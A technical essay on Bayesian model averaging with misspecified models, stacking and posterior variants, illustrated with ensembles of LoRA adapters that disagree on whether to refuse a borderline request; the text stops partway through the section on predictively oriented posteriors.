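# Bayesian Model Averaging with Wrong Models, and What Disagreement Among Fine-Tuned Adapters Tells Us

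## What is an ensemble of fine-tuned adapters, and what does it mean to report or collapse its spread?

An ensemble of fine-tuned adapters is a set of versions of one language model. The versions share nearly all their parameters, but each has its own small trained addition, called an adapter. Suppose a user asks how burglars defeat a common lock, a question on the border between harmless and harmful. Of ten versions whose adapters were trained on the same data, five refuse and five comply. The system's operator can report this spread, or collapse it by averaging the ten into a single answer that doesn't show the split.

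Something close to this happens in practice. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) attached ten adapters to each of three fairly small language models, using a training method that encourages the adapters to specialise, and measured how often they refused requests. On the model Nemotron-3-8B, the refusal rate for borderline requests averaged 0.485, with a variance of 0.141 across the ten adapters. The variance would be 0.25 if half the adapters always refused and half never did. It was 0.046 for openly toxic requests and 0.00001 for unambiguous ones.

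### One base model, ten adapters

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response y to the request x, written p(y | x). The probabilities of all possible responses together form the model's predictive distribution for x. The probability of refusing is the sum of the probabilities of every response that amounts to a refusal. In the running example, this probability is 0.95 for five of the adapters and 0.05 for the other five.

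A language model that has only been pre-trained on a large body of text just continues text. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to give higher probability to example responses, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses pairs of responses in which a labeller has marked one as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran SFT on 2.15 million question-and-response pairs, then DPO on 260,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning, and they describe this sequence as typical. *Rufus-Air* (2026) goes straight from SFT to a series of reinforcement-learning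 stages. Both approaches produce a single set of parameters, which has to accommodate conflicting preferences if the labellers disagreed.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the work of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, makes it cheap to have many sets. A layer of the network multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

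h = W₀z + BAz

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 4 or 8. In GPT-3, where a layer is 12,288 numbers wide, a square weight matrix has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 98,304 entries (2 × 12,288 × 4), which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues report that the whole model takes up 350 gigabytes and one adapter 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

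Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used this saving to build ensembles, typically of five adapters, on a model with 13 billion parameters. Each member had about 6 million trainable parameters of its own. Every member begins as exactly the base model, because training starts with B at zero, which makes BA zero too. The members diverge at the first step because the first update to B depends on A, which starts at different random values in each member. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks in an ordinary ensemble start from unrelated random weights, which gives them a source of variety that fine-tuned members lack.

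Running an ensemble takes more compute than running a single adapter. An operator with one adapter can add BA to W₀ once and then run the merged model with the same compute as the base model; *BaLoRA* (2026) describes this merge as the usual last step. In an ensemble of ten, every member must process the request to produce its prediction. This extra compute is one reason to ask whether the differences among members are worth having.

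### Prior, posterior and the price of a bad prediction

Bayesian statistics supplies a rule for weighting candidate models. Let θ stand for the parameters of one candidate and D for the data, a list of inputs xₙ with their outcomes yₙ. The prior π₀(θ) is the weight that a candidate has before the data arrive. The posterior is its weight afterwards:

π(θ | D) ∝ π₀(θ) × ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; rescaling makes the weights add up to one. A candidate gains weight in so far as it gave high probability to what happened. The posterior predictive distribution is then the average of the candidates' predictions under these weights:

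p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

For a finite list of models M₁ to M_K, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) computes the weighted average Σₖ p(y | x, Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D). If two models assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to a refusal and have equal prior weight, one training example in which the labeller's response is a refusal moves their weights to 0.95 and 0.05. The posterior predictive probability of a refusal is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

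An ordinary ensemble, such as the one Wang and colleagues use, instead gives each of its M members the weight 1/M, however well it fits. Equal weights would approximate a posterior if the members were random draws from it, but separate training runs do not in general produce such draws.

To compare predictions one needs a score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

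log loss = −log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, recommends this score partly because, under mild conditions, it is the only one that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome and still rewards honest probabilities. An adapter that gives refusal 0.95 loses 0.05 nats when the data contain a refusal and 3.00 nats when they contain compliance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra log loss to expect from predicting with p when the true distribution is p*:

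KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y | x) log [ p*(y | x) / p(y | x) ], summed over all outcomes y

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. Suppose that labellers refuse the borderline request half the time. The adapter at 0.95 has an average log loss of 1.52 nats, whereas a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the adapter's KL divergence from the truth is 0.83 nats. By symmetry, the adapter at 0.05 is equally far off. None of the ten adapters is close to the truth, but their plain average is 0.5, which is exactly right.

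### When no candidate is true

Statisticians call a model class misspecified if it does not contain the process that produced the data. Disagreement among labellers makes a class misspecified only if it has a structure that no single model in the class can reproduce. If half of the labellers would refuse a request and half would comply, a single model can reproduce that split with a refusal probability of 0.5.

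DPO, for example, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has one hidden reward and the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose half of the labellers follow such a reward, preferring response a to b 95% of the time and b to c 95% of the time, while the other half toss a coin. The whole group then prefers a to b in 72.5% of comparisons, and likewise b to c. Any single reward that fits those two figures implies that the group prefers a to c about 87% of the time. The actual figure is about 75%, because the coin-tossers still choose a over c only half the time. So every single-reward model is wrong about this group, although an equal mixture of two such models is right.

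José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, sorted problems of this kind by how the list of candidates, which they wrote as M, stands to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the usual definitions:

- In the M-closed setting one of the candidates is the true model, though nobody knows which.
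- In the M-complete setting a true model exists outside the list, and the analyst keeps to the list because it is easier to compute with or to explain.
- In the M-open setting the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for want of time, expertise or computing power.

The distinction between the last two is not firm. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that authors define them differently, and *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) distinguishes them mainly by whether anyone has formulated an acceptable model of what they believe. For adapters, the distinction between M-closed and these two matters more, because BMA assumes M-closed. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, observe that common BMA software makes this assumption by default.

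Post-training on human judgements looks like an M-open problem, because nobody can write down the process by which a large group of annotators, who interpret their guidelines differently, produces its labels. Large-sample results still require a fixed truth for predictions to approach, so *Frequentist Oracle Properties* adopts M-complete as a working assumption for them. Yao regards both M-closed and M-complete as simplifications, with rare exceptions such as computer simulations. That seems right for adapters too. A theorem about "the true distribution" of labels describes an idealised labelling process, and it is useful to the extent that the real process is stable enough to resemble one.

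### Two meanings of "collapse"

An ensemble can collapse in two quite different ways, and the word often covers both.

One way the spread can collapse is through concentration, where the weights, which began at a tenth each, gather on a single adapter until the other nine have no influence. The system then refuses the borderline request with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which adapter has the weight. An ensemble with fixed equal weights can also collapse if training drives all ten adapters to the same parameter values, leaving ten copies of one model. Outside the M-closed setting, BMA tends to concentrate its weights as data accumulate because of how the posterior multiplies likelihoods.

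The other is pooling. All ten adapters keep their weight in the ensemble, but the operator averages their predicted probabilities and passes on only the average, here 0.5. Averaging the adapters' weight matrices instead would produce an eleventh model, whose refusal probability could differ from 0.5.

Pooling can be undone because the operator still has the ten adapters, whereas concentration destroys the alternatives, which can then be recovered only by retraining or from a saved copy. But pooling hides disagreement among the adapters from anyone who receives only the pooled answer. A pooled probability of 0.5 could come from five adapters predicting 0.95 and five predicting 0.05, a variance of about 0.20, or from all ten predicting 0.5, a variance of zero. Reporting the spread means passing on that variance, or the ten separate predictions, along with the average.

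Drawing a response from the pooled distribution amounts to picking one adapter at random and letting it answer. About half of the people who send the borderline request would get help and the rest would be refused, with no sign to either group that the other outcome was just as likely.

It is not obvious whether the spread should be called uncertainty, or which kind. Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, given the available inputs, as when two careful labellers judge the same request differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data is commonly expected to reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) describes both in much the same way, but warns that the descriptions are meant to guide intuition and are not precise definitions.

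These meanings are provisional because researchers dispute the definition of "epistemic". Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner left with only two candidate models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". The ten adapters are nearly in this situation. One school of thought counts it as maximal epistemic uncertainty and another as almost none. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to researchers using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several distinct mathematical quantities.

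An operator whose ten adapters split five against five may be seeing a real conflict in the training data, which more data of the same kind would not remove. The split could also come from a shortage of data or from the adapters' different random starting points. Bayesian averaging over wrong models tends to erase such a split, even where keeping all ten adapters would predict better than any one of them. A training method can preserve the split, but it may also cause some of the spread. Whether a deployed system should show the split to a user or reviewer, or pool the ten adapters into one answer, depends on the cause of the split and on what the recipient could do with the information.

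## Why does Bayesian averaging settle on one model when all of them are wrong?

The weights in Bayesian model averaging depend on how much probability each model gave to the whole data set. If a model Mₖ has parameters θₖ still to be learned, that probability is its marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the model's own prior:

p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

Each weight is proportional to this times the model's prior probability, so the odds between two models are

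p(M₁ | D) / p(M₂ | D) = [p(M₁) / p(M₂)] × [p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂)]

Statisticians call the last ratio the Bayes factor.

A finished adapter has nothing left to learn, so its marginal likelihood on n fresh examples is just the product of the n probabilities it gave to the outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [p₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p₂(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Suppose the examples are independent draws from a true distribution p*. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value, which is the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the truth. For large n, then,

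log odds ≈ n × [KL(p* ‖ p₂) − KL(p* ‖ p₁)]

The bracket stays fixed as n grows, so the odds grow exponentially. This happens even if both models are poor, because the formula depends only on the gap between them. With as many examples as the 260,000 preference pairs in *WildTrace*, even a gap of 0.001 nats per example gives expected log odds of 260, or odds of about 10¹¹³ to 1.

When models have parameters to learn, their posterior probabilities also depend on how many parameters they have and on the prior placed on them. In large samples, each extra parameter lowers a model's log odds by about half of log n, a correction that Huggins and Miller (2020) include in their analysis in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. To show the effect of the prior, Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1 and whose normal prior has a scale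 of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. Either effect can determine which model is favored when the data set is small and the models are otherwise close. Neither grows as fast as n, so a fixed gap in KL divergence eventually outweighs them.

### Two wrong models of a coin

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and two models of it. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.2. They start with equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each tail divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After 60 heads and 40 tails the odds are

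4.5⁶⁰ / 8⁴⁰ ≈ 1,170 to 1

in favour of A. The KL divergences lead to the same figure: A is 0.311 nats from the truth and B is 0.382, and a hundred times the difference is 7.07, the logarithm of about 1,170.

BMA now predicts heads with probability 0.90, because B keeps less than a thousandth of the weight. The expected log loss of this prediction is 0.98 nats per toss, compared with only 0.69 for ignoring the data and always predicting 0.5. Before the first toss, the equal weights gave a prediction of 0.55, which was much closer to the truth. So a hundred tosses made the average worse, although weights of four sevenths and three sevenths would have made it exactly right. More tosses don't help, since after 600 heads in 1,000 the odds against B are about 5 × 10³⁰ to 1.

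### An average of losses

One can also see the result without following the odds. The posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem over all possible ways of distributing weight. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, write it as the distribution Q that minimises

−∫ (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ π₀) / n

The first term measures fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior π₀. As n grows, the penalty becomes negligible relative to the data term.

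The data term is linear in Q because it averages the candidates' separate log losses using the weights in Q. That average can't be lower than the smallest loss, so a point mass on the best single candidate minimises the term. For the coin, if q is the weight on A, the long-run data term is 0.984q + 1.055(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1. Moving from q = ½ to q = 1 lowers the data term by 0.035 nats and adds a prior penalty of (log 2)/n, which is 0.007 nats at a hundred tosses.

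Bayesian averaging settles on one model because its criterion takes the logarithm before averaging. If the criterion scored the averaged prediction instead, the logarithm would come after the averaging, and the line would become a curve whose lowest point could lie between the two ends.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work that uses the same optimisation problem to defend the posterior even when the models are wrong. The problem doesn't require any model to be true, and its KL penalty ensures that updating on the data in two batches gives the same answer as updating on all of it at once. On this view, the posterior remains valid for anyone who accepts the criterion. That seems a fair defence if the aim is to learn which parameter value fits best. It is much weaker if the aim is prediction, because a forecaster using BMA incurs the loss of the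 averaged forecast and has no reason to minimise the average of the individual losses.

### What the theorems require

The argument so far is informal. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and gave an example in which it never converges to a fixed distribution over that set. Berk (1970), *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true. Exponential families, which include the normal and coin-tossing models, satisfy these conditions under mild assumptions.

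Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, described the shape of the posterior as it shrinks. For independent observations from one fixed distribution, their result needs:

- a single parameter value θ* that minimises the KL divergence from the truth, in the interior of a finite-dimensional parameter space;
- a log-likelihood that is smooth near θ*, and a KL divergence that curves upwards from θ* in every direction;
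- a prior density that is continuous and positive around θ*;
- a way of telling θ* apart from distant parameter values statistically, so that the posterior shrinks towards it at the usual rate.

The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data makes it ten times narrower, however wrong the model is. Kleijn and van der Vaart had already proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior gathers near the KL minimisers if the model class is not too complex and the prior puts enough mass near those points.

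The 2012 paper also shows that the posterior's width is generally wrong. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with variance 1 to data whose variance is 4. The 95% posterior interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be, and it contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. So a posterior over wrong models can understate even the uncertainty about which of them is best.

LoRA adapters fail the uniqueness condition. Replacing B by BC and A by C⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix C, leaves the product BA unchanged, so infinitely many parameter values give the same model. Berk's 1966 result, which allows a set of limit points, fits this case better. If every point in the set gives the same predictions, the lack of uniqueness makes little practical difference, because the predictions converge even though the parameters don't. It becomes a problem when two points tie for closest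 to the truth but give different predictions.

### Models that are equally wrong

When two models are equally far from the truth, the expected log odds stay at zero, but the posterior rarely stays near one half in large samples. Yang and Zhu (2018) showed this in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, using a fair coin and two models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If x of the n tosses are heads, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model are (0.4/0.6) raised to the power 2x − n. This exponent follows a random walk with no preferred direction, and its typical distance from zero grows like √n. The posterior probabilities stay between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of n/2, which has a probability of 27% at 1,000 tosses, 8.8% at 10,000 and 0.9% at a million. With enough tosses, one of the two models, determined by chance, almost always gets nearly all the weight.

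The ten adapters from the running example, five at 0.95 and five at 0.05, are in this position when labellers split evenly. Each label multiplies or divides the odds between the two groups by 19. With 100 labels, any result other than 50 to 50 gives one group odds of at least 361 to 1. This would happen in 92% of such samples, and BMA would then give that group more than 99% of the weight.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause much the same trouble in samples of ordinary size. When Yang and Zhu changed the 0.4 model to 0.42, making it slightly less wrong than its rival, the worse model still received more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses. They say the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". Similarly, if the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 gives 55 heads in 100 tosses instead of the expected 60, the odds are more than 50,000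 to 1 in favour of B, the worse model. About 18% of samples have 55 or fewer heads.

Yang and Zhu also found that these swings require distinct models. If two models make the same predictions at their best-fitting parameter values, the posterior probability still varies between data sets but doesn't concentrate at 0 and 1. In their coin example, the worse model did not get strong support when both models erred in the same direction, as with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42. Their practical concern was evolutionary trees, where posterior probabilities near 100% are so common that biologists often report only the lower ones, and different analyses sometimes give near-certainty to conflicting trees.

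In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found similar instability in published work. One case was a well-known macroeconomic model with eight restricted variants, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. Some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, and five different models did so at least once. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people, the posterior conclusively favored one region as the one that received the sound signal, but a non-negligible fraction of resampled data sets conclusively favored a different region.

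To find the cause, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor across data sets for two linear regressions that assume the same known noise variance σ²:

Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*² / σ²) × ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖² / σ² + ½ (σ*² / σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ*² is the true noise variance, μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the models' closest possible approximations to the true means, and H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's fitted values. The Bayes factor is therefore erratic when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has flexibility the other lacks, and when both understate the noise. How wrong the models are has no direct effect, though very wrong models can differ more from each other.

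The formula holds for linear regression, and nobody has derived its counterpart for language models. But its first term suggests that BMA weights would be least trustworthy when the adapters' approximations differ most, and a method that trains adapters to differ increases those differences before the weights are computed.

### One model for all of the data

In a benchmark comparison by Pedro Domingos, BMA performed worst among several ways of combining models. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that such criticism misunderstood what BMA is for, and that the result was unsurprising because BMA is a form of "soft model selection". It predicts on the assumption that exactly one of the models produced all of the data. The weights express doubt about which model that was, and the doubt disappears as the data accumulate.

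Minka's example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each of the three candidate models uses a different circle and assigns a point to "o" if it lies inside that circle. An equal vote among the three is always right. BMA starts with equal weights, but as the training set grows it shifts weight to the topmost circle, which fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls. Minka adds that if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the second.

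BMA assumes that a single source produced all the data. In the coin example with equal prior weights, this means that somebody picks model A or model B once and then makes all 100 tosses with it. The probability of a particular sequence with 60 heads is then ½ × 0.9⁶⁰ × 0.1⁴⁰ + ½ × 0.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰. An equal mixture instead assumes that somebody picks A or B afresh before every toss, which gives the same sequence a probability of 0.55⁶⁰ × 0.45⁴⁰, about 4 × 10¹³ times as large. Labels from a crowd of annotators seem closer to the mixture, because different people judged different examples and no single adapter need resemble all of them.

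Minka's remedy is to keep Bayes' rule but change the candidates, treating every weighted combination of the circles as a separate hypothesis and putting a prior over the combinations. The posterior then concentrates on the best combination, which for the circles is the equal vote. This also seems to me the right diagnosis of the coin problem, though it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

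### A regression that settles too late

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a case in which the posterior takes a long time to reach the best model and performs badly until then. The outcome depends on four input variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise. The candidates were linear regressions on the first p variables, with p ranging from 0 to 50, and later from 0 to 100. All of them assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false in the simulated data. Each observation is equally likely to be ordinary, with noise of variance 1/20, or "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero.

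The easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, and the four-variable regression is still the best candidate by both KL divergence and squared error. Yet the posterior moved towards models with far more variables. Up to about 100 observations, the expected squared error of the Bayesian average was about three times that of the best model. The average eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points and made the noise constant, standard Bayes performed very well and the extra variables did no harm.

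Over the same stretch of data, the Bayesian average had a *lower* cumulative log loss than the best single model. It mixed many complicated regressions into a predictive distribution that no single candidate could produce, very narrow at the easy points, where it scored extremely well, and somewhat off elsewhere. So the posterior had not yet concentrated. Its spread improved log loss but worsened squared error, so any judgment of an unconcentrated posterior has to specify which score matters.

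Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. But the experiment shows that the large-sample theorems can be a poor guide to samples of realistic size. The standard model-selection alternatives they tried, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble with the same data, so the problem is not peculiar to Bayesian methods.

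### Tempered, Gibbs and bagged posteriors

Their repair was to weaken the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below one:

π_w(θ | D) ∝ π₀(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)ʷ

Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, learns w from the data. It tries a range of values and keeps the one for which single models drawn from the posterior would have predicted each next observation best. In one of their examples it chose a w of about 0.4. In the regression experiment it quickly found the right number of variables, needing only about twice as many observations as in the correctly specified case, as one would expect when half of the points carry little information.

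SafeBayes does not preserve spread, though. Because it scores models one at a time, it favors a posterior concentrated on models that are individually good. Tempering with any fixed w multiplies the log odds by w, but they still grow in proportion to n. With w = 0.4, the coin takes 250 tosses to reach the odds it otherwise reaches in 100. Shrinking w in proportion to 1/n would stop the growth, but the final weights would then depend on the constant the analyst picked.

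Tempering can correct the width of the posterior. For the normal model with variance 1 and data with variance 4, setting w to ¼ gives intervals of the right width. Jewson notes that a single w generally can't correct the width for every parameter at once, and describes methods that adjust the shape of the posterior instead.

A Gibbs posterior replaces log loss with another loss function ℓ, giving each parameter value a weight proportional to π₀(θ) × exp(−ℓ(D, θ)). This is usually done for robustness. Log loss goes to infinity as the probability of an outcome goes to zero, so a few outliers can move the best-fitting value a long way, and a bounded loss prevents this. But the data term is still an average of separate losses, so, as McLatchie and colleagues point out, the posterior still concentrates, but on a different point. In the coin example, squared error would pick model A, as log loss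 does.

Bagging reduces the swings between near-equal models. Huggins and Miller draw many new data sets of size M from the original n observations, with replacement, compute the posterior on each, and average the results. About a hundred data sets are usually enough. For two equally wrong models, the ordinary posterior probability of the first tends to 0 or 1 with equal chance. With M = n, the bagged probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if M grows more slowly than n (but faster than √n), it tends to one half. Bagging also makes strong support for the worse model much rarer. In one case, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 data set in 50, while the bagged posterior gives that model more than 90% probability in fewer than 7 in 100,000. When one of the models is true, bagging makes the probabilities slightly less decisive.

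Applied to the coin, with exactly 60% heads in every sample and M = n, the three methods predict heads with these probabilities:

| Tosses | Standard BMA | Tempered, w = 0.4 | Bagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a hundred tosses the bagged prediction is close to the true probability of 0.6, because many of the resampled data sets favour model B. By 10,000 tosses hardly any do, and the bagged posterior has settled on A like the others. Bagging keeps both models indefinitely only if they are exactly tied, and even then it doesn't optimise the weights for prediction. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.580, A and B would be equally wrong. With M growing more slowly than n, the bagged weights would approach one half each and the prediction would approach 0.55, although a weight of 0.54 on A would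 give 0.58.

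## When does a mixture of wrong models predict better than the best one?

Stacking chooses the weights on a set of models by how well their combined prediction scores. In the version that Yao and colleagues developed for predictive distributions, the weights solve

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

Here D₋ᵢ is the data set without example i. Leaving out each example before predicting it stops a flexible model from getting weight by memorising the data. Doing this exactly would require refitting every model n times, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the refits.

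The two coin models have nothing to learn, so leaving out a toss changes nothing. If a share f of the tosses are heads and model A has weight w, the quantity to maximise is

f log(0.2 + 0.7w) + (1 − f) log(0.8 − 0.7w)

The mixture's log score peaks where 0.2 + 0.7w = f, so that the mixture predicts heads exactly as often as they occurred. With 60% heads, w is 4/7 and the prediction is 0.6. Its expected log loss is 0.673 nats per toss, the lowest any prediction can reach, compared with 0.984 for model A alone. Stacking also works better than BMA when the sample is unlucky. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, BMA gives nearly all the weight to the worse model. Stacking weights the two models equally and predicts 0.55, for an expected loss of 0.678.

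### When mixing helps

Suppose instead that the coin landed heads 95% of the time. The formula would give model A a weight above 1, but weights can't exceed 1, so A would get all the weight. Both models would give heads too low a probability, so no average of them could predict better than A.

A simple test separates the two situations. Let p₁ be the best single model, and move a small amount of weight from it to another model p₂. The expected log score of the mixture then changes at the rate

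E[p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)] − 1

with the expectation taken under the true distribution. The expected log score is a concave function of the weights, so a mixture beats the best single model exactly when some other model has an expected ratio above 1. For the coin with 60% heads, the expected ratio for B is 0.6 × (0.2/0.9) + 0.4 × (0.8/0.1) = 3.33. With 95% heads it is only 0.61. Most of the 3.33 comes from tails, to which A gives a probability of just 0.1. A second model is therefore worth adding if it gives a good probability to outcomes that do happen and that the best model nearly rules out, even if it is worse overall.

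McLatchie and colleagues use this difference to classify misspecified model classes:

- Misspecification is *trivial* if some single model scores at least as well as every mixture. The coin with 95% heads is an example.
- It is *non-trivial* if some mixture scores better than every single model.
- A class allows *convex recovery* if some mixture equals the true distribution. This is a special case of non-trivial misspecification, and the coin with 60% heads belongs here.

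The single-reward models in the earlier preference example also allow convex recovery.

In an intermediate case simulated by Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The best single candidate, with mean 3, is 0.08 nats from the truth in KL divergence. Putting about 60% of the weight on mean 3 and 40% on mean 4 reduces this to about 0.01. No mixture can reach zero, because mixing candidates with different means always gives a variance above 1. If the data instead had mean 3 and variance ¼, every candidate would already be too wide, mixing would make the fit worse, and the misspecification would be trivial.

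### How stacking performs

Yao and colleagues ran this simulation with samples of 3 to 200 observations. BMA moved towards the candidate with mean 3, while stacking kept a combination and had the better log score except in extremely small samples. They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy had its own prior weight, so BMA shifted towards that candidate and predicted less well. The stacked prediction stayed the same apart from numerical noise. This is useful for an ensemble of adapters, some of which may be near copies of one another.

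In another simulation, the outcome depended on 15 variables, and each of the 15 candidate models was a regression on only one of them. Stacking had the best log score of seven methods, and BMA lost its advantage over picking a single model as the sample grew. Yao and colleagues also tried nested regressions, the largest of which was true. Given enough data, nearly every method found the true model, but BMA did not, because of the priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable in very small samples.

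The leave-one-out approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that standard, an adapter with 6 million parameters would need about 30 million examples. An operator could avoid this by freezing the adapters and fitting the ten weights on held-out examples, which is a much easier estimation problem.

Yao and colleagues' two applications to real data show that stacking can spread weight across several models or give some of them almost none. In the first, they combined eight logistic regressions to predict which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch from an arsenic-contaminated well to a safe one. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves, but a plain logistic regression got 0.09, even though the flexible model contains it as a special case. The plain model dampened an erratic stretch of the flexible curve at very short distances. In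 the second, which used 94 observations from US Senate elections, stacking gave almost no weight to any regression that used one of two closely correlated measures of the candidates' appeal. They reported weights and fitted effects for both applications but no held-out scores, so the evidence of better prediction comes from the simulations.

Le and Clarke (2016) also gave a theoretical argument for stacking in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*. They proved that the average leave-one-out score of a weighted combination approaches its expected score under the posterior predictive distribution. In large samples, choosing weights by stacking is therefore the Bayes action, the decision with the lowest posterior expected loss. The theorem covers log loss, squared error and absolute error, under conditions on the smoothness and tails of the predictions. It applies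 to M-complete problems but not to M-open ones. Le and Clarke call a problem M-open when nobody can conceive of a true model, so there is no distribution under which to define the convergence.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* points out that Le and Clarke's convergence holds under the posterior marginal distribution of the outcome, which is built from the candidate models, not under the process that generated the data. This is awkward when all the candidates are wrong. The later paper works with the true process and proves, for stacked predictions from Bayesian linear regressions, that the ratio of the stacked loss to the loss of the best possible weights tends to 1. It argues that a similar existing result carries over to logistic regression. Neither paper covers language models.

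### The score of the average

Stacking starts from a finished list of models. The predictively oriented (PrO) posterior of McLatchie and colleagues applies the same idea to a distribution Q over all parameter values. With log loss, its criterion is the Bayesian one with the logarithm taken after averaging over the models instead of before:

Bayes: minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ π₀)/n

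PrO: minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ π₀)/n

For the coin with 60% heads, leaving aside the small prior penalty, the two criteria compare as follows:

| Weight on A | Average of the losses (Bayes) | Loss of the average (PrO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.055 | 1.055 |
| 1/2 | 1.020 | 0.678 |
| 4/7 | 1.015 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The general version allows any proper score, meaning one on which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. It also divides the prior penalty by a learning rate λₙ instead of n.

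For log loss, the PrO posterior satisfies

Q(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) × exp[ (λₙ/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) / P_Q(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

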